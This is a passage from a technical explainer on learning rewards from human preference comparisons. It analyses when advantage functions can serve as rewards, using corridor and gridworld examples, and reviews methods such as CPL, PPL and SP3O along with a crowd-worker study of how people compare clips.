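provided that the agent uses the original discount factor. The summed advantage is therefore minus the return that the policy loses compared with optimal behaviour. For example, the values of the corridor's coin-toss policy are 1 below the optimal value at $s_1$ and 2 below it at $s_2$, so with $A^*$ as the reward the policy gets $-1$ and $-2$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every policy, $A^*$ preserves the whole ranking of policies.

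Taking the expectation also removes luck from the reward. In the earlier risky choice, the agent could take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble that won 11 or lost 10 with equal probability. The optimal value is 0.5, so a shaped reward that depends on the outcome would be 10.5 after a win and $-10.5$ after a loss. $A^*$ gives 0 for gambling and $-0.5$ for playing safe, whatever the outcome. An agent that learns from $A^*$ can therefore find the better action by trying each one once, while an agent that learns from the true rewards would need about 1,800 gambles before the average gain of 0.5 was twice its standard error.

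### Changing the discount factor

Using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies under any discount factor, but it preserves the ranking of policies only under the discount factor used to compute $V^*$. The optimal policies don't depend on the discount factor because, in the proof of the zero-maximum theorem, $\gamma$ multiplies the value of the next state, which is zero.

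In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in two steps, waiting is worth 1.96 with a discount factor of 0.99, so taking the 1 has an advantage of $-0.96$. An agent trained on these advantages waits even if its own discount factor is 0.6, whereas with that discount factor and the true reward it would learn to take the 1.

Under the partial-return model, one-step comparisons leave the discount factor undetermined. Knox and colleagues point out that if the judge's answers reflect optimal advantages, any discount factor gives the right behaviour. But the developer then cannot make the agent more or less patient by changing the discount factor, because $A^*$ already includes the judge's patience.

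Discounting can change the ranking of the other policies. Suppose one policy's only mistake is an action with advantage $-1$ on its first step, and another's is an action with advantage $-2$ on its third step. Without discounting, their advantages sum to $-1$ and $-2$, so the first policy is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sums are $-1$ and $-0.5$, so the second policy looks better.

Most shaped rewards are less robust than this to a change of discount factor. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a guess at $V^*$ as the potential and trains the agent with a smaller discount factor, which makes learning easier because the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead. If the guess is exact, the agent can ignore the future altogether. If the guess is poor, the smaller discount factor can change which policy is optimal. In the earlier corridor table, potentials of 1 for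 $s_2$ and 3 for $s_1$ gave a shaped reward of $-4$ for stepping from $s_1$ to the goal and $-1$ for staying. An undiscounted agent still goes to the goal. But an agent with a discount factor below 0.75 never leaves $s_1$, because staying forever is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is then better than $-4$.

### Distorted advantages

By the zero-maximum theorem, any reward function that is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action has the same optimal policies as $A^*$, even if its negative values are far from those of $A^*$. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, it is an optimality-preserving transformation of the true reward, with $\Psi = 0$ in every state.

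The ranking of the remaining policies can change even if the distorted function puts all the mistakes in the right order. In the corridor, an agent that stays in $s_1$ three times before moving on loses 3, and an agent that goes back once loses 2. If a distorted function still gives $-1$ for staying but $-10$ for going back, the totals become $-3$ and $-10$, so the worse behaviour gets the higher score. An error-free judge who compares only single steps could produce such a distortion, since those comparisons don't show the size of a mistake.

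### The advantage of a policy that is not optimal

A judge who cannot work out the best way to continue might instead judge each action by what the agent will probably do next. The developer then learns something closer to the advantage $A^\pi$ of the agent's current policy.

The algebra is the same as before, with $V^\pi$ in place of $V^*$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

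So $A^\pi$ is also an expected shaped reward. Using it as the reward with the original discount factor preserves the true reward's ranking of all policies, and therefore its optimal policies.

Greedily choosing the action with the highest $A^\pi$ in each state is less reliable. This is one round of *policy improvement*, a standard step in reinforcement learning. The new policy is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state, but it may not be optimal, because $A^\pi$ is calculated as if the agent follows $\pi$ after the current action.

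The difference appears if the corridor also has a lift from $s_2$ straight to the goal, with a reward of $-2.5$. Walking there gives a total reward of $-2$, so taking the lift is a mistake. The current policy is still the coin toss, which never takes the lift.

| State | Action | Coin-toss policy's advantage | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | toward | +1 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | stay | −1 | −1 |
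| $s_2$ | lift | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| $s_1$ | toward | +1 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | stay | −1 | −1 |
| $s_1$ | back | −3 | −2 |

From $s_2$, a greedy agent takes the lift, because walking has an average return of $-3$ under the coin-toss policy, which wastes time in $s_1$. The agent's return from $s_2$ rises from $-4$ to $-2.5$, but the best possible return is $-2$. A second round would correct this, because the agent now walks straight to the goal from $s_1$, so under the new policy walking from $s_2$ has an advantage of $+0.5$ over the lift.

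An agent that sums the coin-toss advantages finds the best route immediately, because walking gives $1 + 1 = 2$ and the lift gives 1.5. But it needs a discount factor above 0.5, since otherwise the second step of the walk is discounted too heavily. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses this dependence on the discount factor. It takes the value function of a given policy as the potential and starts training with a low discount factor, which it gradually raises to the original one. The agent relies mainly on the potential at first and can still find the optimal policy by the end. In the corridor, such an agent would start by taking the lift and later switch to walking.

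### The soft advantage

Suppose the agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a temperature $\tau$. Like the entropy-regularised expert, it takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}$, where $V$ is the soft value function. Taking logarithms gives the *soft advantage*:

$$A_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Anyone who knows the policy and the temperature can therefore compute the soft advantage without knowing the reward or any values. (If the agent has a penalty for departing from a reference policy instead of the bonus, the formula uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Token-level rewards for language models rely on this version.)

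In the corridor with a temperature of 1, the soft advantages in $s_1$ are $-0.87$ for toward, $-1$ for stay and $-1.54$ for back. In $s_2$ they are $-0.46$ for toward and $-1$ for stay. Even the best action has a negative soft advantage because the agent doesn't always take it. The zero-maximum theorem therefore doesn't apply, but a similar result holds when the soft advantage is used as the reward. The soft value is then zero everywhere, so a second agent with the same bonus and temperature would learn exactly the same policy as the first, whatever its discount factor.

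If the second agent gets no bonus for randomness, it should sum the soft advantages, because acting greedily on them can lose reward. At the junction described earlier, the left exit has a reward of 0.5, and the right path leads to a room with three exits, each with a reward of 0. The soft advantages are $-1.04$ for left, $-0.44$ for right and $-1.10$ for each exit from the room. A greedy agent goes right and gets a reward of 0. An undiscounted agent that sums them gets $-1.04$ for left and $-0.44 - 1.10 = -1.54$ for right, so it correctly goes left. Knox and colleagues recommend greedy use over summing, but their argument applies to the ordinary optimal advantage.

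### Comparing policies without the reward

Summing works because the soft advantage is also an expected shaped reward, with the soft value function as the potential. Van der Laan and colleagues and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* both use this to prove that the log of an observed policy can replace the unknown reward when a researcher compares policies. If $\pi$ is the observed policy and the temperature is 1, then for any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

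$$V^{\pi_1}_{\log\pi}(s) - V^{\pi_2}_{\log\pi}(s) = V^{\pi_1}_r(s) - V^{\pi_2}_r(s).$$

For example, a researcher who has seen only the choices of the entropy-regularised expert in the corridor can compare walking straight to the goal with tossing a coin at every step. Starting from $s_2$, the direct walk has a log-probability total of $-0.46 - 0.87 = -1.33$. The coin-toss policy stays once in each state on average, which adds $-2$ and gives $-3.33$. The true returns are $-2$ and $-4$, so the difference is 2 in both cases. (The theorems assume a discount factor below 1, but the same cancellation works in the corridor because the goal has a value of zero.)

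The same substitution can predict how the expert would respond to losing an option. Suppose staying becomes impossible. Solving the soft Bellman equation again without "stay", using the old log-probabilities as the reward, gives 86% for toward in $s_1$, the same as with the true reward. Rescaling the expert's old percentages in $s_1$, 42% for toward and 21% for back, gives only 66% for toward, because it leaves out the effect of no longer being able to stay in $s_2$.

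These results need several assumptions:

- The expert must maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, or behave like the economists' decision-maker with Gumbel-distributed payoffs. The log-probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational expert equal $A^*/\tau$ minus a different amount in each state, and this amount is not a shaping term. In the corridor, they would make staying once in $s_2$ appear to cost 1.31 instead of 1.
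- Every action must have a probability above some positive minimum, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.
- The researcher must know the temperature to get the size of the differences right, but not to rank the policies.
- The transition probabilities and the discount factor must be the ones the expert faced.

The junction shows why the discount factor matters. With a discount factor of 0.5, the log-probabilities total $-1.04$ for left and $-0.44 - 0.55 = -0.99$ for right, so right looks better, even though left is better under the true reward at every discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that researchers need the exact reward only for questions such as what would happen under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, or what the rewards themselves mean.

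### Who does the planning

The optimal advantage is an unusually easy reward to learn from. Q-learning keeps an estimate of $Q^*$ for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update replaces the old estimate completely. With $A^*$ as the reward, the highest estimate in every state is always zero, so each estimate is correct after a single try. In a corridor of 100 states with the true reward, the estimate for walking from the far end cannot be reliably correct until the estimates for the next state are, and the same is true of each later state until the goal.

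Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial $Q$-values implies that using $V^*$ as the potential has the same effect on learning as keeping the true reward and starting every $Q$-value at its state's optimal value, which is $-1$ in $s_1$ and $-2$ in $s_2$. The estimates for the optimal actions are then correct from the start, and the agent only has to learn how much worse the other actions are.

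Normally nobody can give an agent this head start. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* points out that using $V^*$ as the potential is circular, because computing it requires the solution that the agent is supposed to find. A judge who follows the regret model supplies that solution, having already worked out how good each decision is, and the developer learns this from the comparisons.

But then the reinforcement learning is redundant, because acting greedily on $A^*$ is optimal without further planning. Knox and colleagues regard training on $A^*$ as a waste of computation and of experience in the environment, and the agent may also behave badly while it learns. If there are very many actions, finding the best one may still require a search, but only over the actions in the current state.

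### A blocked passage

The zero-maximum theorem holds for any transition probabilities. So if the environment changes but its states and actions stay the same, an agent retrained with the old $A^*$ as the reward has the same optimal policies as before, even if they no longer work.

Suppose somebody blocks the passage between $s_1$ and the goal in the corridor with the lift. Moving toward the goal from $s_1$ now leaves the agent where it is. Under the true reward, an agent in $s_1$ should go back to $s_2$ and take the lift, for a total of $-3.5$. But the old $A^*$ still gives 0 for moving toward the goal in $s_1$, because it was computed when that move reached the goal. It gives $-2$ for going back and $-0.5$ for taking the lift. The agent therefore pushes against the blockage forever, with a true reward of $-1$ per step, and more training won't help.

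Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward of this kind "entangled" with the environment it came from. They studied the soft advantage, which the simplest form of their method recovers from demonstrations. In several of their experiments, agents trained on it in an altered environment imitated the expert's old policy and failed at the task. They also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must also depend only on the state to give the right policy under all transition probabilities. An advantage has to vary between actions, so it cannot meet this condition.

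A shaped reward that takes the next state as an input would handle the blockage correctly, as with the swapped controls earlier. Computing it requires the true reward and $V^*$ separately, but comparisons by a regret judge reveal only $A^*$, which combines them. Separating them requires the same remedies as with demonstrations, such as a state-only reward or a second environment.

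## Simulations in which a learned advantage is used as a reward

An agent trained with the exact optimal advantage as its reward learns the right behaviour because the highest value in every state is zero. A function $g$ fitted to a judge's answers need not have this property. A constant added to every value cannot be detected from comparisons between segments of equal length, and a limited number of answers leaves a different error in each state. Knox and colleagues ran simulations to measure the harm this causes. A program that knew the true reward answered comparisons according to the regret model, and a learner fitted $g$ to the answers. The researchers then compared acting greedily on $g$ with summing it as a reward.

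### A constant in the corridor

Suppose the developer has learned the corridor's optimal advantages with a constant $c$ added to each. Moving toward the goal then has a value of $c$, staying has $c-1$ and going back has $c-2$. Greedy use is unaffected, because moving toward the goal still has the highest value. But an agent that sums the values collects $c$ again on every step, so a longer path collects more of it. Without discounting, three paths from $s_1$ have these totals:

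| Path from $s_1$ | Total | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | $c$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stay once, then go | $2c-1$ | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay ten times, then go | $11c-10$ | −10 | −4.5 | 6.5 |

Each extra step the agent stays changes the total by $c-1$. When $c > 1$, the agent maximizes this total by never arriving, even though it loses 1 in true reward at every step.

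The threshold is 1 because the optimal advantage is the true reward plus a shaping term. Adding $c$ to the advantages therefore has the same effect on the best behaviour as adding $c$ to the true reward of $-1$ per step, which makes it $c-1$, a positive reward when $c$ exceeds 1. Discounting raises the threshold to $1/\gamma$, because staying forever is worth $(c-1)/(1-\gamma)$ and going to the goal is worth $c$. The threshold is 2 with a discount factor of 0.5, but only about 1.001 with the 0.999 that Knox and colleagues used to keep their sums finite.

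A negative constant added to the learned advantages can make an agent quit a task it should continue. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on patrol, and it can switch itself off for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, patrolling forever is worth 10, so patrolling has an advantage of 0 and switching off has an advantage of $-10$. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too low and are used as rewards, patrolling forever is worth $-15$ and switching off is worth $-11.5$, so the robot switches itself off immediately.

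A negative constant can also make the agent finish in the wrong place. Suppose $s_2$ in the corridor has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of $-5$, so that taking it has an advantage of $-3$. With a constant of $-4$ and no discounting, walking from $s_2$ to the goal totals $-8$ and taking the trapdoor gives $-7$, so the agent takes the trapdoor.

Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards to a mean of zero, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. The corridor's five advantages have a mean of $-0.8$, so normalising adds 0.8 to each and the agent still reaches the goal. If $s_1$ had one more action, with an advantage of $-3$, the mean would be about $-1.17$. Normalising would then add more than 1 to each advantage, and the agent would stay forever. Adding an action that no sensible agent would take can therefore change whether the agent finishes its task. Christiano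 and colleagues avoided this problem because their episodes had a fixed length.

### Loops with a positive total

When the errors differ between states, no single constant describes them. Knox and colleagues instead consider *loops*, which are paths that start and end in the same state, and add up the learned values along each one. If some loop has a positive total, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever and has no reason to end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, each loop lowers the agent's return, so the agent ends the episode. An error in one state can create a positive loop. For example, the learned values might be correct in $s_2$ but 1.5 too high in $s_1$, which makes staying in $s_1$ worth $+0.5$ per step.

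Whether this bias does harm depends on the task. It leads to the following predictions about which use of $g$ performs at least as well as the other:

| Best loop under the learned values | Ending the episode is optimal | Continuing forever is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive total | Greedy use | Summing |
| Negative total | Summing | Greedy use |

Summing the learned values can work better than acting on them greedily because it can correct a local mistake. If the learned values in $s_1$ are $-0.6$ for moving toward the goal and $-0.4$ for staying, a greedy agent stays forever. An agent that maximizes their sum leaves at once, because leaving now totals $-0.6$, while staying once and then leaving totals $-1.0$.

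All four entries in Knox and colleagues' table are reversed, both in the preprint and in the version published at the AAAI conference. The table contradicts their explanation that a positive loop makes the agent avoid the end of the episode. Such an agent cannot be the better one in a task where ending is optimal, so the error is in the table.

They tested the prediction on 90 small gridworlds, each three or five cells high and one or two wide. In 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it kept moving forever for a reward of 1 per step. For each gridworld they fitted $g$ to 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, using segments of one or two steps and judges that made either random errors or none. This gave 1,080 runs. Greedy use and summing produced different returns in 75 runs, and the difference was in the predicted direction in 73 of those. In the other two, both policies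 were close to optimal.

These figures are good evidence for the direction of the bias, which also follows from the arithmetic, but weaker evidence for how often the bias matters. The 75 runs are 7% of the total, but that share depends on which gridworlds the researchers chose. The two policies had equal returns in the other runs, but that does not mean both were good. Knox and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis by studying 90 small gridworlds and report no test on larger ones.

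A developer who knows the transitions can check a learned function for positive loops before training an agent on it. It is harder to predict, before fitting the function, whether it will have any, because Knox and colleagues have not worked out what determines the sign of the best loop.

### Padding segments past the end

Comparisons can reveal the constant if the developer pads segments that end early with zero-reward steps in an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves. Consider two three-step segments that start in $s_1$. In one, the agent goes straight to the goal and spends two steps in the absorbing state. In the other, it stays in $s_1$ for two steps and then goes to the goal. The regrets are 0 and 2, so the judge prefers the direct segment 88% of the time.

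With a constant $c$ in the learned values, the direct segment scores $c$ and the other scores $3c-2$. The direct segment leads by $2-2c$, which matches the judge's answers only if $c = 0$. The predicted probability that the judge picks the direct segment would be 50% if $c = 1$ and 12% if $c = 2$.

This works because the developer fixes the value of the padded steps at zero. If the developer learned their value too, the constant could apply to them, and the developer would again be unable to detect it from the comparisons. The constant would then be harmless as long as the agent kept collecting it after reaching the goal, since every path would contain the same number of steps.

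Knox and colleagues tested padding in 30 randomly generated gridworlds, from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells. Each segment began in a random state and consisted of three random actions. In the tests without padding, they discarded any segment that ended before its last step and drew another. When the judge made no errors, padding significantly improved the summed version at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. It made little difference to greedy use.

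The caption below these results attributes the improvement to greedy use, but it almost certainly swaps the two names. A constant cannot affect greedy use, and the main text reports that padding has no noticeable effect on it. The appendix also reports that the summed version performs poorly without padding.

Padding also moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, especially with more comparisons, but not exactly to zero, so some bias toward or against ending the episode remained. The preprint concluded that mistaking an advantage for a reward was not ruinous when averaged over many runs. The published version more cautiously concluded that it is typically not ruinous once the developer has dealt with this weakness in tasks of variable length.

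### Why not subtract the maximum?

A more direct remedy is to subtract the highest learned value in each state:

$$g_{\text{shifted}}(s,a) = g(s,a) - \max_{a'} g(s,a').$$

The highest value in every state is then zero, so the zero-maximum theorem applies even if the other values are wrong. An agent that sums the shifted values should choose the same actions as a greedy agent, and Knox and colleagues found no difference in return between them in 90 small gridworlds. The shift removes the errors that come from summing, but it doesn't correct mistakes about which action is best.

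Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against it. If a developer is confident that the judge followed the regret model, they can use $g$ greedily and skip the reinforcement learning. Otherwise, they risk destroying a correct reward. If the corridor's judge actually followed the partial-return model and the developer learned the true reward of $-1$ for every action, subtracting the maximum would turn every reward into zero and make every policy optimal, including staying forever.

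The shift also requires finding the highest value of any action, which is difficult when there are very many actions. Padding avoids both problems. It gives the end of the episode a reward of zero, which is correct under both preference models, and it doesn't change the values after they are learned.

### Learning speed

The exact advantage is easy to learn from because it makes planning unnecessary. To test whether a learned approximation has the same benefit, Knox and colleagues fitted $g$ to 100,000 error-free comparisons in each of 100 gridworlds and used it as the reward for Q-learning. The agent learned faster from either $g$ or the exact advantage than from the true reward. Acting greedily on $g$ did better than all three because it required no trial and error.

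The comparison somewhat favours the learned advantage, and different Q-learning settings might narrow the gap. Knox and colleagues chose the settings by testing them on ten learned advantage functions already known to produce optimal behaviour, not on the true reward. They also started all $Q$-values at zero, which is the correct value for an optimal action when the reward is the exact advantage.

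The program that answered the comparisons also had almost exact advantages, which is possible only because the gridworlds are small enough to solve. The learner stored a separate value for each state and action, so the simulations don't test how a neural network's errors generalize to states that no segment contained. They also can't show whether people answer comparisons by regret, because the program was designed to answer that way.

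### Learning the policy directly

If greedy use is better than summing, a developer might prefer a method that produces a policy without the second step. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) fit the policy itself to the comparisons. Researchers had tested earlier methods based on the regret model only in simple gridworlds.

The new method, CPL, relies on the identity between the soft advantage and the logarithm of the policy, $A_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model gives

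$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\tau\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_{1,t}\mid s_{1,t}) - \tau\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_{2,t}\mid s_{2,t})\Big).$$

The learner adjusts $\pi$ until these probabilities match the judge's answers. There is no separate reward or value function, and no reinforcement learning.

The undetectable constant disappears because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. In $s_1$, the entropy-regularised expert's probabilities are 42%, 37% and 21%. Adding 0.5 to their logarithms would multiply each by 1.65, so they would sum to 165%. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from a judge who follows the soft regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy.

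The theorem depends on the judge using soft advantages. Suppose the judge uses ordinary optimal advantages and compares a step in a state with only one action to a step in a state with three equally good actions. Both steps have an advantage of zero, so the judge is indifferent. But a policy must give the only action a probability of 1, and the probabilities of the three good actions can average at most a third, so no policy fits this judge exactly. With equal thirds and a temperature of 1, CPL predicts that the judge prefers the only action 75% of the time. The mismatch is harmless here because the three actions are equally good.

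Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL's implied advantage function is always the soft optimal advantage for some reward, however few comparisons there are. This rules out advantage functions that no reward could produce, but the guarantee is weak. As with demonstrations, almost any policy is optimal for some reward, and that reward may be quite different from the judge's.

With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. Suppose all the comparisons are between moving toward the goal and staying in $s_1$. They determine only the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions. Probabilities of 42% for moving toward the goal, 37% for staying and 21% for going back fit the data as well as 4.2%, 3.7% and 92.1%, so the learner could end up with a policy that nearly always goes back.

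Hejna and colleagues therefore change the loss to favour actions that appear in the data. They multiply the score of the less preferred segment by a number $\lambda$ below 1. In the example, dividing both probabilities by ten now worsens the fit, because the preferred action's score falls by more than the other action's weighted score.

CPL was tested on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, with camera images as input. It matched methods that used reinforcement learning, was 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) later drew on CPL because of the same two concerns that had motivated CPL: doubts that people judge by reward, and the computational difficulty of the reinforcement-learning step.

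### Who was acting in the clip?

The optimal advantage scores an action as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong score when the recordings come from agents of different abilities. They define negative regret as

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the recording. In the corridor, moving from $s_2$ toward the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. But if the agent tosses a coin at every step, it will waste one further step in $s_1$ on average. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, $Q^\pi$ is $-3$ and $V^*$ is $-2$, so the same move now scores $-1$. (The regret model of Knox and colleagues would still give it zero.)

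Cho and colleagues describe how a learner can go wrong by ignoring which agent produced each recording. Suppose a skilled agent gets 20 by turning left, while a clumsy agent does better by turning right, which gets it 10. Comparisons of the skilled agent's recordings then favour turning left, and comparisons of the clumsy agent's recordings favour turning right. A learner that assumes all the recordings came from an optimal agent has to attribute this conflict to chance in the environment, and can learn to turn right.

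Their method, PPL, labels each segment with the policy that produced it. It doesn't need to learn $Q^\pi$, because Cho and colleagues prove that, with soft values,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state. The return that the acting agent will later lose therefore depends only on how far its policy departs from the optimal one in the states it later visits. PPL scores each step by subtracting this future departure from CPL's score. In practice, PPL computes the departure over only the next few steps, using the rest of the segment as a sample of the agent's behavior. With zero lookahead steps, PPL reduces to CPL.

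Cho and colleagues compared PPL with three other methods on six MetaWorld tasks. One simply imitates the preferred segments. Another, P-IQL, fits a reward to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning. Since a program generated the answers from estimated regret, P-IQL is a case of an advantage-like signal used as a reward in a much larger environment than a gridworld. The third was CPL. Some datasets mixed recordings from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. "Dense" datasets compared all pairs of segments, and "sparse" ones used each segment in only one comparison. Averaging the reported success rates over the six tasks gives:

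| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar recordings, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar recordings, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed recordings, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed recordings, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. P-IQL had a higher success rate than PPL in 10 of the 24, although Cho and colleagues write that PPL consistently outperforms the other methods. On average, PPL leads P-IQL by between 3 and 8 percentage points, but by only 1 to 5 without the task of picking objects out of a bin. PPL uses about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

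CPL's results are the most surprising. Hejna and colleagues had found that it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, but here it did worse on average than imitation in every dataset and beat P-IQL in only one of the 24 combinations. The quality of the answers may partly explain the difference. Both teams used a trained value estimator as the judge, but Cho and colleagues did not retrain theirs on the recorded data, and they warn that their answers may be noisier. All four methods received the same answers, though, so CPL seems to tolerate such noise less well than P-IQL does.

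The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the added constant, because MetaWorld normally runs every episode for a fixed number of steps. P-IQL's good results are therefore consistent with Knox and colleagues' finding that an advantage-like signal can work well as a reward when the agent cannot gain by changing the length of the episode.

The benefit of the labels depends on knowing which policies produced the recordings. When these are unknown, PPL can assume that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance slightly when the recordings were similar but substantially when they were mixed, which is where the labels matter most. The simulations also don't show whether people take the agent's ability into account, because the judge was a value estimator from a policy that always succeeded.

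### Using comparisons without fitting a function

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, keeps the policy improvement step and drops the fitted function $g$. In the robot simulations, the judge answers each comparison 50 times. If 37 of the answers favour the first segment, SP3O uses the log-odds, about 1.05, as the estimated difference in return. SP3O then makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely, in proportion to the difference. Limits on each update keep the policy close to the one that produced the segments.

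SP3O uses only the differences between the judge's scores for segments of equal length, so a constant in those scores cancels and doesn't add up over an episode. The update can still account for later rewards because each score includes an estimate of what the agent will achieve after the segment ends. Assmus and colleagues prove that, if these estimates are correct and the segments come from the current policy, the average update points in the same direction as it would with the true reward.

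Real estimates contain errors, which makes the length of the segments important. If the judge sees $N$ steps per update in segments of length $L$, and its estimates are wrong by at most $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Longer segments move the judge's guess further into the future, where discounting reduces its effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, increasing the length from 5 to 50 steps reduces the weight on the judge's error from 0.96 to 0.61. But the same number of steps then yields a tenth as many segments, so the other term in the bound grows by a factor of 3.2. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the best length increased with the number of steps shown to the judge, as the bound predicts.

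Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that don't fit a reward, in three simulated robot tasks. SP3O used comparisons of segments, and the other three used comparisons of whole trajectories. At the longest time horizon, SP3O achieved the highest reward in every task with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. For two of the other methods, the judge saw as many steps as SP3O's judge did, and for the third it saw fewer. SP3O's judge also used information from beyond the steps it saw, because it calculated what would follow a segment from the actual rewards in the rest of the recording. A person watching a short clip would have to guess what would follow.

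The method would also need more answers than people could realistically give. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, covering 45 pairs of whole trajectories requires 2,250 pairs of segments per update. At 50 answers per pair, the 100 updates in the experiment would need more than 11 million answers. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI judges or a model of the judge's preferences. Such a model could bring back some of the problems of a learned reward.

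They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text, with single sentences as the segments. For the same amount of change to the model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O, the method it generalises. When the replies were longer, SP3O learned faster and the other two learned more slowly. But the automatic judge scored each sentence only on its own toxicity, with no estimate of what would follow, so this experiment did not test the preference model behind SP3O.

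The robot experiments do not cover the situation that caused trouble in the gridworlds either. Assmus and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the time horizon, so they left out environments in which episodes often end early.

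## Studies of how people compare behaviours

The researchers wrote the programs in these simulations to follow a preference model. Whether a reward learned from people is an advantage depends on how people choose between behaviours. Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper starts from the premise that regret describes these choices better than partial return does. Their evidence was a study in which 50 crowd workers compared clips of a delivery van.

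### The delivery game

In the game that Knox and colleagues built for their 2022 paper, a van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. On every other move, it loses 1 on white road or 2 on brick. It loses 1 more for hitting a roadblock and gains 1 for collecting a coin. The van can collect the same coin repeatedly, but the coin never more than offsets the loss from the road, so the van can't gain by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to find. The difficulty of finding the best route makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that judges can recognise optimal decisions.

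The workers were all in the United States and earned $5 each. The instructions gave all rewards in dollars. The workers drove the van on practice maps, then on the study's map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could choose either clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

Of the 143 workers who took part, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules. Another 35 at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Removing both groups left 50 workers and 1,812 answers, so the results come from the third of the workers who understood the game best.

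The game allows nearly 30 million pairs of three-move clips. Knox and colleagues sampled pairs with a wide range of differences in reward and in position, including many on which the two models disagree. For example, suppose one van drives three cells away from the destination and stops on a coin, while another drives three cells toward it, all on white road. The first has a partial return of $-2$ and the second $-3$, so partial return favours the first. But the first van ends three moves further from the destination than it started, which gives it a regret of 5. The second has a regret of 0, so regret favours the second.

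They later collected a second batch of answers solely to help the partial-return model, which had performed terribly on the first. In these pairs, one clip ended the episode and the other didn't, or the two clips ended it after different numbers of moves. (The paper counts 1,437 answers in the first batch and 311 in the second, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unexplained.)

### Which model predicts the answers?

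Knox and colleagues tested whether people count only the reward within a clip. If they do, a change in the van's position should not affect their choices among pairs with the same gap in partial return. For gaps of 1 and 2 points, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

They then compared how well the models predicted answers that had not been used to set the models' scale. They also fitted a more flexible model, which gives separate weights to the optimal value of the starting state, the reward within the clip and the optimal value of the final state. The other models are special cases of it:

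| Model | Weight on start | Weight on reward | Weight on end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct optimal values | 0 | 1 | 1 | not reported |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Weights fitted to the answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

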